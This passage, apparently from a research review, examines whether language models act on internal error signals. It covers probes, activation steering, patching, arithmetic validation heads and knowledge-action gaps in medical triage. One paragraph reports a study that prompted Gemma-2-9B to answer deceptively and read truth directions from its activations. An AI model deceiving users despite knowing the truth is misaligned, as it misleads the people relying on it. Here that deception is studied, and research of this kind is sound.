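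Next, the researchers generated up to 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 traces, this gave 62% accuracy in the 3B model and 70% in the 7B model. Picking a trace at random gave 56% and 72%, and taking the most common answer gave 75% in both. Asking the models to review their solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points in each model. Asking only when the answer was wrong raised accuracy by 1 point.

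Neither selecting traces nor asking for a review changes the model's activations, so these two results can't show whether the model uses the signal. If the probe can barely choose between traces of one problem, much of its high AUROC probably comes from separating hard problems from easy ones. Even perfect detection gained only 1 point in the review test, so the obstacle there was repairing the error, although the prompt only told the models to correct any errors they found, not that there was one.

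Steering does bear on causation, but the researchers may have used a poor direction. They fitted the probe to activations in which every coordinate had been rescaled to vary by the same amount, while the simplified code in their appendix subtracts the probe's weights from the raw activations. Suppose one coordinate normally varies by 10 and another by 1, and the probe weights them equally after rescaling, so that its reading is

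h₁/10 + h₂

For h = (10, 1), the reading is 2. Removing the direction (1, 1) from the raw activation is meant to remove the signal, but it leaves (4.5, −4.5), which gives a reading of −4.05, opposite in sign and about twice as large.

Even when scaled correctly, a good probe's weights can make a poor steering vector, as they did for instruction precedence in Llama-3.1-8B. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected true answers shifted the models' preference for them only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference of means did. A failure to steer with probe weights is therefore weak evidence that no direction would work.

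### What fifteen problems can show

Yuan and colleagues regard activation patching as their strongest test. They took problems that a model solved only some of the time and inserted activations from a correct trace into a new attempt, either replacing the new activations completely or blending the two. For comparison, they also subtracted the error direction on the same problems.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
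|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with activations from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, 30% from the correct trace | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, 50% from the correct trace | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Patching can damage a computation for reasons unrelated to error. Two solutions to the same problem differ in wording and length, so at a given position one may be in the middle of a number while the other is starting a sentence. Averaging their activations may create a state that no text would produce. That would explain why the even blend did much worse than full replacement, even though full replacement inserts twice as much of the correct trace. Patching from a second wrong trace would be a useful control. If it did as much harm, the harm would not depend on whether the source was correct.

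Patching works better when the inserted activation suits its new position. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took single activations from written-out reasoning and inserted them where the model was about to answer the same question directly. For almost every question, at least one patch produced the right answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. Trying many patches per question makes such successes more likely, but random vectors of the same length reproduced only 20.7% of them.

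The 7B model's rise from 33% to 47%, which is apparent evidence that the signal can correct errors, may reflect only two more right answers. Yuan and colleagues don't give the number of problems behind the table, but 15 is the only total below 30 that can produce the 7B model's 33%, 20%, 7% and 47%, with 5, 3, 1 and 7 right answers. The 3B column fits 23 problems.

On this count, subtracting the error direction gained two problems. If it fixed two and broke none, the chance of so one-sided a result when fixes and breaks are equally likely is

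2 × (½)² = 0.5

If the subtraction fixed more than two and broke some, the probability is even higher. The general steering test also showed almost no gain in this model at similar strengths. So there is little reason to believe the subtraction helped.

The small sample weakens the negative conclusion just as much. To bring that probability below 0.05, the edit would have had to fix at least six problems and break none, since 2 × (½)⁶ is 0.03 but 2 × (½)⁵ is 0.06. The unedited model had only ten wrong answers, so the test could have missed an edit that corrected half of them. The fall from five right answers to one under the even blend could also be chance, but the 3B model's fall from 15 right answers to none is far too large to be chance.

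### A failure signal in medical reasoning

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, by Ming Liu, tests steering on a much larger sample, the 1,273 test questions of the medical exam benchmark MedQA. Liu studied errors that the paper calls overthinking, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answers a question that it gets right in at least six of ten attempts. These errors should be among the easiest to correct, because the model can usually find the answer.

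A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct traces reached 81.5%. Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed linear steering, varying the direction, strength and number of layers. None reliably improved accuracy. The main version changed it by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4.

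Liu attributes this to an overlap between the failure signal and activity the model needs for the task. For each of three kinds of failure, Liu computed the vector from the average failed trace to the average correct one. The overthinking vector had 88% of its squared length along a direction shared by all three, so a step of length 1 along it moves the activations 0.94 along the shared direction and 0.35 along anything specific to overthinking. Steering along the shared direction alone cut accuracy by 12.1 points. By contrast, a vector for refusing harmful requests had almost no component along the shared direction.

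All three vectors point from wrong traces towards correct ones, so some similarity is expected, and the 88% doesn't by itself show an overlap with medical reasoning. Better evidence comes from erasing the overthinking direction, which fixed 131 answers and broke 177, a net loss of 3.6 points. Erasing ten random directions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points on a subset of 300 questions. However, an activation's component along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes the activation very little. The component along the overthinking direction may be much larger, in which case some of the lost accuracy could come from the size of the edit.

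Liu acknowledges that the direction could be part of correct reasoning, rather than merely overlapping with it. In either case, the direction influences the output, even though steering along it doesn't correct answers. When Liu reran three conditions, steering changed 38% to 56% of the model's answers and shifted them towards one option letter, so much of that influence may have been a push towards that letter.

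Liu also trained a small neural network to edit the activations, so that the edit could depend on the current state. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), fixing 140 answers and breaking 104. Accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, so the gain needs replication. Using a correctness probe to choose among ten reasoning traces raised accuracy more, by 5.3 points, but a majority vote raised it by 7.4.

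### Which failures the probes miss

Liu's definition of overthinking excludes questions the model can seldom answer, but most error probes don't distinguish these from other questions. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted incorrect reasoning traces from Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard maths problems by whether the model could have recovered. They restarted each trace from many points, usually eight times per point, and recorded how often the model reached the right answer.

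If no point in a trace led to success more than 10% of the time, the researchers called the failure a capability gap. If even the last point exceeded that rate, they called it a near miss. In the remaining traces, recovery was possible only up to some step. The researchers then checked which errors a probe trained on final correctness missed, counting an error as missed if the probe gave the trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

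| Type of failure | Missed in Qwen3 4B | Missed in Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Recovery lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe therefore missed most of the traces in which going back a step would have helped. A probe trained differently on the same activations reversed the order of the last two types. In the 8B model, the original probe rated a trace lost at one step as more likely to be correct than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the alternative. The activations evidently don't contain one fixed ranking of how badly a trace has gone wrong.

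Finding the decisive step was harder still. In the 4B model, a probe trained to find it came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the trace. The labels are noisy because the researchers restarted the model only a few times from each point, so a better probe might be hard to recognise.

Much of the general error signal was also available in the text. A classifier using eleven features of the whole trace, such as how often the model backtracked, reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe. This gap is much smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues found at the first step.

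More than half of the wrong traces in both Qwen3 models came from capability gaps, which would make almost any attempt at correction look ineffective. Inability does not explain Qwen2.5-7B's failures well, though. It solved 70% of the problems with its usual single attempt, but 91% at least once in 12 attempts.

### What a null result leaves open

A model can have the same information in more than one place, and it can also compensate for an ablation while it runs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing some attention heads makes others more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups by removing the main circuit and then testing which previously weak components now matter.

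Some apparent compensation for a removed component, called self-repair, comes from rescaling. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. Suppose two perpendicular components of lengths 3 and 4 both support an answer. Together they have length 5, so their support after rescaling is (3 + 4) / 5 = 1.4. Removing the shorter one leaves 4 / 4 = 1.0, whereas with the original scale it would leave 4 / 5 = 0.8. The measured loss is therefore 0.4 instead of 0.6, although the other component has not changed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this effect explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

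Backup mechanisms can hide the effect of removing a signal, but they are a less convincing explanation when adding the signal does nothing. The edit may instead have been made in the wrong place. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on the last token of finished traces but steered while the model was still writing, when the same direction may mean something else. Liu checked for this problem in one experiment. A correctness probe trained on last tokens gave 93% of the tokens in unfinished solutions less than a 50% chance of belonging to a correct solution, although the model gets about two thirds of the questions right.

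An edit can also correct some answers while breaking others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* warns that ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce. If an intervention corrects 5% of answers and breaks another 5% in this way, accuracy stays the same. Researchers should therefore count corrected and broken answers separately, as Liu did.

A positive control tests whether a method can change some behaviour as intended. Yuan and colleagues report neither a positive control nor a random-direction control. Liu used the same code to make Llama refuse more borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 at the best setting, layer 27 with a strength of 6. This shows that the code works, but the main medical experiment steered around layers 15 to 17 at a strength of 1.5. The result also doesn't establish that such an edit could redirect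 a long chain of reasoning.

*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems by training a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic game. The model combines six numbers to reach a target and writes BACK when it abandons a line of play. A program can check exactly whether the target is still reachable, so the labels don't depend on a few noisy restarts. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of a trace.

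The researchers steered attention heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream at many points in the game, using probe weights, differences of means and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None brought a consistent improvement. In one test on 256 problems, the best intervention fixed five answers and broke three. Because so many attempts failed, this is much better evidence than a single failed edit would be that no fixed vector will correct the model's reasoning, at least in a model this small.

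But the steering did change how long the traces were and how often the model wrote BACK. A direct test of whether the signal influences the search would measure when the model wrote BACK. If the model uses a signal that the target is out of reach, strengthening that signal should make it go back more often from positions where the target is still within reach, and weakening it should make it continue from dead ends. Either result would show influence, even if the model solved no more problems.

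### Changing an answer without making it right

Sadeghi and Becker show that a signal can strongly influence a model's answers but do little to correct some of its errors. In a test on factual questions, they steered three models towards "unknown", using the difference between questions the models never answered correctly in six attempts and questions they answered correctly at least once. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the models had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated the same wrong answer.

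The same steering rarely produced a right answer. When a model's usual answer was wrong but one of its other attempts had been right, steering corrected 11% of answers in Llama and 3% in both Qwen and Gemma. Random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, respectively. The models already abstained on most of the questions used to define "unknown", so the vector may partly represent abstention. Even so, the results show that a signal can affect whether a model answers without helping it answer correctly.

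Correcting an error takes more information than abstaining. A model can abstain by answering "I don't know" to any question, but to correct an error it needs the right answer to that particular question, which a vector that only means "this is wrong" doesn't contain. Such a vector could still help by making the model reconsider, if the model can then find the answer. On tasks with a fixed set of labels, it could also help by offsetting a bias towards one of them. That may be why MERA, a method that steers along error probes more strongly when the predicted error is larger, has achieved notable gains in accuracy. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes those gains but notes that MERA is designed mainly for supervised tasks, not open-ended text.

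In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) greatly improved accuracy by building a separate direction for each question. They took activations from the model's written reasoning on that question and inserted each one at the point where the model was about to answer directly. They then averaged the activations that led to the right answer, subtracted half the average of those that didn't, and rotated the model's own activation to point in the resulting direction. Over 25 tasks, accuracy on direct answers rose from 46% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models scored higher this way than with full written reasoning.

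Building each direction required the correct answer, so this method can't correct errors on a question whose answer isn't already known. Averaging the directions within each task removed the benefit completely, leaving accuracy at 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. Each direction may therefore encode the answer to its own question, or a step towards it, rather than a general signal that the reasoning is sound. One test would be to build directions in the same way from activations that lead to a particular wrong answer. If those directions made the model give that wrong answer just as reliably, the original directions would be supplying answers rather than correcting errors.

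## Are there internal checks that do change the outcome?

Steering along an error signal rarely corrects a model's reasoning, but some internal checks do change what a model writes. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes an early example, an SAE feature in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on faulty code, such as a division by zero or a misspelt variable name. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

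The output changed as the feature's content predicts, in both directions. But these were individual examples, and the interventions were extreme, since an SAE feature's strength is never naturally negative. Later experiments test similar checks on more cases with better controls.

### Returning to the question

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday tasks, such as adding fractions or organising a closet, and steered it towards an unrelated subject at every token of its answer. In one case, the model was explaining how to calculate probability while being steered towards human body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on.

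A second language model split each reply wherever Llama openly started again, and scored each attempt. Llama restarted in 7.4% of steered replies, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of steered replies. Four smaller models restarted and improved their score in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, no model restarted in any of the 7,892 replies.

To find features involved in restarting, the researchers took one normal reply to each of their 38 prompts and shuffled the replies, so that every prompt was paired with an answer to a different question. They then searched for SAE features whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs, and found 26. Both sets contain the same prompts and replies, so a feature that responds only to a topic or style should be equally active in both and cancel out, as suggested earlier for misleading code. This makes the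 26 features a candidate conflict signal for a mismatch between a question and its answer.

The researchers then clamped the features to zero during steered replies.

| Condition | Replies | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed (three sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

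Removing the selected features cut the number of restarts from about 361 to 268, a much larger drop than chance would produce if the replies were independent. First attempts scored about the same as before, averaging 27.4 out of 100 compared with 26.3, and about half of the restarts still succeeded. So the features affect whether the model starts again, but not how often the restart succeeds.

The random features matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they were active, but only on normal replies. In replies where the model later corrected itself, the selected features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in replies that needed no correction. Removing the selected features may therefore have disturbed the model more at that point than removing the random ones did. A stricter control would match the random features to the selected ones on off-topic text.

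McKenzie and colleagues caution that they have not isolated a clean monitoring circuit. Only 14 of the 26 features were significantly more active on mismatched replies, and some were more active on matched ones. On 20 new prompts, removing only the features that were more active on mismatched replies reduced restarts from 9.6% to 5.4%, and removing only the others reduced them to 4.6%. Removing the second group should have had no effect if the 26 features simply detected off-topic text. Successful corrections on the new prompts fell from about 12 to between 7 and 9, out of about 240 replies per condition, but these counts are too small to show much.

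The model can restart just from reading off-topic text in its own reply, without detecting the steering itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic reply and let it continue, it restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison with steering on, it restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Steering therefore makes both detection and recovery harder. Removing the 26 features from the unsteered model would test more cleanly whether they detect the mismatch, because nothing else would be disturbing the activations.

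The researchers also tested whether the model resists the steering after a restart. Under a simpler scoring method, steered text with no helpful context scored 8.7, a steered continuation of an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the text after a natural restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic words explain only about half of the recovery. But they counted only episodes in which the final attempt improved, so the natural text may score higher partly because of that selection.

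Instructing Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect than the ablation. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. The success rate per restart hardly changed, so the model could have recovered in many replies where it normally carried on off topic.

### Heads that compare two numbers

In arithmetic, researchers can see more of what a check compares. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. So Jane has 13 apples", and asked whether each solution was valid. They put a wrong number in the equation, in the final sentence or in both. A model got credit only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version.

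| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models all predicted the right result for these sums every time when the text stopped at the equals sign. Yet they mostly accepted "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 16 apples". This suggests that they check whether the two written numbers match, not whether the sum is right.

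The researchers found attention heads that perform this comparison. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. These heads link the digits of the final answer to those of the equation, and the link between the second digits is strong only when the digits are the same. (The first digit is always 1, because every number is between 10 and 19.)

To test whether the model uses these heads, the researchers took prompts with the same wrong number in both places and replaced the attention weights of six heads with weights from a prompt in which the two numbers differed. The model then rejected many more of the faulty solutions, as expected if these heads signal whether the numbers match. Patching a few such heads had the same effect in the other three models.

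However, the researchers multiplied the copied weights by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model. A head's attention weights at each position normally add up to 1, so the patched weights added up to more than 3, which no prompt could produce. The experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not how much they contribute at their natural strength.

### Connecting the calculation to the check

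A model that can do the sum could compare its own result with the written one, but Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that it computes the result too late to do so. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct result only in the later layers, well after the heads in layers 12 and 13 had compared the digits. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even at earlier tokens, so those heads cannot use a result that first appears in later layers.

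The researchers tested this explanation by moving the result to an earlier layer:

h₁(second digit) → h₁(second digit) + h₂₂(first digit)

Here h₁ and h₂₂ are the residual stream at layers 1 and 22, and both digits are in the equation's written result. At the "1" in "5 + 8 = 16", the model has processed "5 + 8 = 1" and is predicting the next digit, which should be 3. The vector from layer 22 therefore probably carries the expected 3 to the position where the text has a 6.

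This edit raised Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors by around 81%, which must mean percentage points if the edit nearly closes the gap, as the researchers state. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much. If the researchers edited both the correct and incorrect versions of each solution, a constant push towards "invalid" is unlikely to explain the gain, because a model also has to accept the correct version.

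This is the best evidence so far that timing can stop a model from using information it has. The edit used only information the model had already computed from the prompt, and moved it to an earlier layer. But the experiment lacks a control that uses a vector from a different sum, one where the model expects a 6. That vector should make the model accept "16" again. If the model still rejected it, the edit would be doing something other than supplying the expected digit.

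The other models give partial support. The edit clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, but helped Llama-3.2-3B less. Llama doesn't split numbers into digits, so it may never have to predict the second digit after reading the "1". The probe could already partly recover the correct result from Phi-3-Mini's middle layers, which could explain why Phi-3-Mini caught more repeated errors than the others. But the probe also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

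### Layers that write a sign

A check can also compete with the layers that write the answer. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions that went wrong because of a single plus or minus sign. Their two tasks were integration by parts and the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a number obtained by adding and subtracting terms in a fixed pattern. In one solution, Qwen2.5-72B correctly worked out the sizes of the four terms but wrote

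345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

The third term should have been −120, which would have given 83. The error came from one wrong minus sign earlier in the solution, and the arithmetic after it was correct.

The researchers replayed such solutions in five open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, up to the token just before the wrong sign. They applied the output matrix at every layer and measured how far the written sign's logit exceeded the other sign's. In 70% to 100% of the errors they could analyse, depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. Correct signs mostly showed the same pattern. The method detects a preference only once it is expressed as an output token, so earlier layers could determine the sign and late layers could convert it into a token.

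They then measured how much each MLP block added to each sign's logit. A layer can favour minus regardless of the problem, which they call a stamp, amplify whichever sign the model is about to write, or push towards the correct sign, which they call a judge. The three kinds differ in which sign they should favour, and the last two columns show, in logits, what two real layers did on determinants.

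| Written | Correct | Minus stamp | Amplifier | Judge | Qwen2.5-72B, layer 75 | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | − | − by 1.72 | − by 2.76 |
| − | + | − | − | + | − by 1.74 | − by 1.13 |
| + | + | − | + | + | − by 1.02 | + by 3.38 |
| + | − | − | + | − | − by 0.72 | + by 2.99 |

Qwen's layer 75 fits the stamp in every row, and Llama's layer 79 fits the amplifier. Neither distinguishes right signs from wrong ones. The table also shows that a stamp can easily be mistaken for a judge, because a layer that always favours minus favours the correct sign when the model wrongly writes a plus.

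### Subtracting the minus direction

To change the signs, the researchers subtracted the output weights for "+" from those for "−", adjusted for the final rescaling and scaled the result to unit length. They then subtracted α times the component along this direction from the output of two late layers at once. Yuan and colleagues made the same kind of edit with their error direction. At the highest standard dose, α = 3, the edit reverses the layers' effect on the sign, so a layer that added 2 logits in favor of "−" now adds roughly 4 in favor of "+".

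In Llama-3.3-70B, the edit flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in which the model wrote a wrong minus sign in integration by parts. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it flipped 3 of 68. The next table combines these errors with the cases the researchers used to choose the layers, and adds the determinants.

| Effect at α = 3 | Llama, determinants | Llama, integration | Phi-4, determinants | Phi-4, integration |
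|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minus flipped | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 |
| Correct minus flipped | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |
| Correct plus flipped | 0 of 72 | 0 of 46 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 66 |

Edits of the same size in random directions flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minuses across all five models, so the effect is specific to this direction. But the edit also overturned nearly every correct minus in Llama, much as a label override would. On Llama's determinants it turned 29 of 68 wrong pluses into minuses, so it isn't simply a constant push towards plus. Reversing the output of a layer that amplifies either sign would flip answers in both directions like this.

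Phi-4's wrong signs led by a median of 17.8 logits on determinants, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The edit typically left 58% of the lead in place, which is still 10.3 logits for a lead of 17.8. The size of the lead is only part of the explanation. Llama's wrong signs in integration led by 14.6 logits on average, but the edit moved the wrong minuses there by 20.7 logits, compared with 9.0 on Phi-4's determinants.

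Redundancy probably explains the rest. About 15 of Phi-4's MLP blocks contribute to the written sign on determinants, and the two edited blocks supply only 19% of the total positive contribution. Even replacing the outputs of all 15 with their averages reduced the lead by just 1.34 logits. At four times the standard dose, editing a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors and 29 of 40 integration errors, so the direction does affect Phi-4's output.

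In Phi-4, removing the sign direction from five layers that Agarwal and colleagues had identified reduced the lead on held-out determinants by only 0.19 logits, while removing it from random sets of five layers reduced the lead by 2.70 on average. They describe Phi-4 as the best-localised of the five models because its lead peaks late most consistently, but in this model their method found the depth at which the sign becomes visible rather than the layers that matter most for it.

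### Do the judge layers prevent errors?

In Qwen2.5-72B, layer 77 pushes hardest towards plus when the model is writing a plus. The researchers call it a rescue layer because it protects correct plus signs from the model's standing preference for minus. But that doesn't mean it judges which sign is correct. Across 59 of Qwen's determinant errors, layer 77 added an average of 1.12 logits to the wrong sign, more than any other MLP block did. In integration by parts, where all of Qwen's errors were wrong minuses, removing the layer's sign component weakened the wrong sign by 0.46 logits. If the layer were judging correctness, removing that component should have strengthened the wrong sign.

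The paper doesn't report the most direct test, which is to remove a judge layer on correct solutions and count the new errors. In the closest experiment, the researchers took correct determinants and replaced the output of Qwen's layer 79, which they treat as a check layer, with its average output on errors. This shifted the scores consistently, by 1.6 logits on average where the correct sign was minus, but flipped only 1 of 123 correct minuses. On solutions that already contained an error, removing a single control or check layer changed the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.45 logits in any model. Removing one of these, a check layer in Mistral Small, slightly weakened the wrong sign.

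There is therefore no good evidence that removing judge layers raises errors. The researchers also designed a test that multiplies a check layer's output by up to 3 on wrong answers, but the results are only in their released data. For now, there is much better evidence for layers that write the sign than for layers that check it.

### Whether the check arrives in time

The proposed checks differ in what they compare and in how much computation follows them.

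| Model | What the check compares | Where it appears | What can still respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Code with what would run correctly | A middle layer | The later layers |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The question with the reply so far | Features from an SAE for layer 50 of 80 | Later layers and the rest of the reply |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Two written numbers | Layers 12 and 13 of 28 | About half the network |
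| Qwen2.5-72B | The written sign with the correct one, if it is a check | Layer 79, the last of 80 | Only later tokens |

The checks that clearly affect the outcome are those the model makes before it has finished computing. This fits the timing explanation, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and interventions, and only Bertolazzi and colleagues tested that explanation by moving information between layers. Timing may also matter for the error signal in chains of reasoning, since researchers usually read that signal at the last token, after the model has written its answer.

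Once a model writes a token, that token becomes input that every layer can process, so information from late layers can reach the early ones. Llama can restart because its off-topic words become part of its input. The replays of sign errors stop at the sign, so they can't show whether a late check would have led to a correction a few lines later.

The same route could provide a simple test of the timing explanation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the model writing its own answer to 5 + 8 before it judges the solution. Its consistency heads would then have a written 13 to compare with the 16, so the model should catch many more repeated errors without any edit to its activations. If it still accepted them, timing could not be the only obstacle.

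## How can the gap between represented and acted-on knowledge be measured?

Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted "5 + 8 = 16" even though a probe could decode the correct result from its later layers. This is an example of a knowledge-action gap, the difference between what a probe can decode from a model's activations and what the model's output reflects. Several papers measure this gap, but their results depend heavily on how they score the probe and the output, and even an accurate measurement isn't enough to identify the cause.

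### Three quantities for one decision

Suppose a model makes the same kind of decision on many cases x, each with a correct answer y. Let h(x) be the model's activations, f a probe trained on other cases, and o(x) the model's output. If S is a score such as accuracy, applied in the same way to the probe and the output, then

D = S(f(h(x)), y)

B = S(o(x), y)

gap = D − B

D is what a probe can recover, and B is what the output reflects. A third quantity, E, is how far the output changes when a researcher changes the representation by an amount δ:

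E(δ) = (share of outputs that change as predicted) − (same share under a control edit of equal size)

Both D and B are measured in runs without interventions, so subtracting one from the other can't show whether the model uses the signal. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the truth direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but only 40% of the model's answers were correct. The prompt told the model to answer deceptively, so this gap was not a failure to use knowledge. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, while removing 16 random SAE features flipped 0.7%. D and B would have been the same if removing the direction had flipped none.

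A gap can also arise at the last step. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and each of the others contained one edit that made it wrong. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50.0%. A probe tested on new logical structures scored 89.8%.

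The model's logits contained most of this information. The "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit was usually higher for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887), but it was above zero for every conclusion, valid or not. Villuri and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0 to about 2.93, a value they fitted on other logical structures, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. This change closed 31.0 points of the 39.8-point gap between the probe and the model's answers. Only the remaining 8.8 points required access to the activations. In Qwen3-4B, the whole gap was 1.8 points.

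Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 84.8% when it replied freely, partly because 113 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Reading its answers from the logits with a fitted cut-off gave 94.2%. A misplaced threshold or the wording of a reply can therefore produce a gap, so a gap alone doesn't show that the model fails to use what it represents.

### A gap of 53 points in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 400 short patient descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the other 256 were benign. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct whether each description required action, and searched its replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "contact your provider".

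| | Model flagged a hazard | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 65 | 79 |
| Benign | 40 | 216 |

Basu and colleagues measure the gap by subtracting the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it flagged, from the AUROC of a linear probe that separates hazards from benign cases. The probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 98.2%, and the model's sensitivity was 45.1%, so they report a gap of 53 points. The model's specificity, the share of benign cases it correctly passed, was 84.4%.

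AUROC describes how well a score ranks cases across all thresholds, while sensitivity depends on a single threshold. The gap can therefore change even if the probe's AUROC stays the same. It would have been slightly negative if the model had flagged every case, because sensitivity would have been 100%, and 98 points if the model had flagged none.

A fairer comparison gives the probe the same specificity as the output, which means allowing it 40 false alarms. Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's sensitivity at that specificity, but they do report an accuracy of 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. The probe therefore missed at most 15 of the 144 hazards and raised at most 15 false alarms. Lowering its threshold until it raises 40 false alarms can only add detections, so its sensitivity at that point must be at least 89.6% (129 of 144).

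| Measure | Probe | Output | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 84.4% specificity | 89.6% to 100% | 45.1% | 44 to 55 |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.8% to 97.1% | 64.8% | 30 to 32 |
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.3% | 26 |

The reported gap of 53 points happens to fall within the first range. But two other measures, each applied in the same way to the probe and the output, give gaps about half that size.

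The output's score also depends on the search phrases. The prompt described the user as a care coordinator, so the model often wrote about contacting the patient's provider, which the original phrases missed. A refined search raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%. The gap at equal specificity would then be 17 to 27 points if the refined search flagged at least 15 benign cases. The original phrases also suited the 21 privacy hazards poorly, since a good reply to those need not mention a doctor or an emergency.

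### What a probe could learn from the source

The vignettes came from two sources, and one supplied nearly all the hazards.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician for the study | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

Suppose a probe detected only the source, perhaps from the writing style, and flagged everything the physician wrote. It would catch 132 of 144 hazards (91.7%) and pass 188 of 256 benign cases (73.4%). For a score with only two values, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

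(0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

This probe would use no medical information. If it flagged physician-written cases at random until it had 40 false alarms, the same number as the model, it would still catch about 54% of the hazards, compared with the model's 45%.

However, the source of the cases can't explain all of the probe's 98.2% AUROC. The 144 hazard and 256 benign cases form 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case, and an AUROC of 98.2% means that the probe ranked about 680 of these pairs wrongly. The physician-written cases alone form 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all 680 mistakes were among these, the probe would have ranked 92% of them correctly. (This is approximate because the AUROC comes from cross-validation.) The model's balanced accuracy on the same physician-written cases was only 57%. Balanced accuracy equals AUROC for a yes-or-no output, so a gap of about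 35 points remains within this source.

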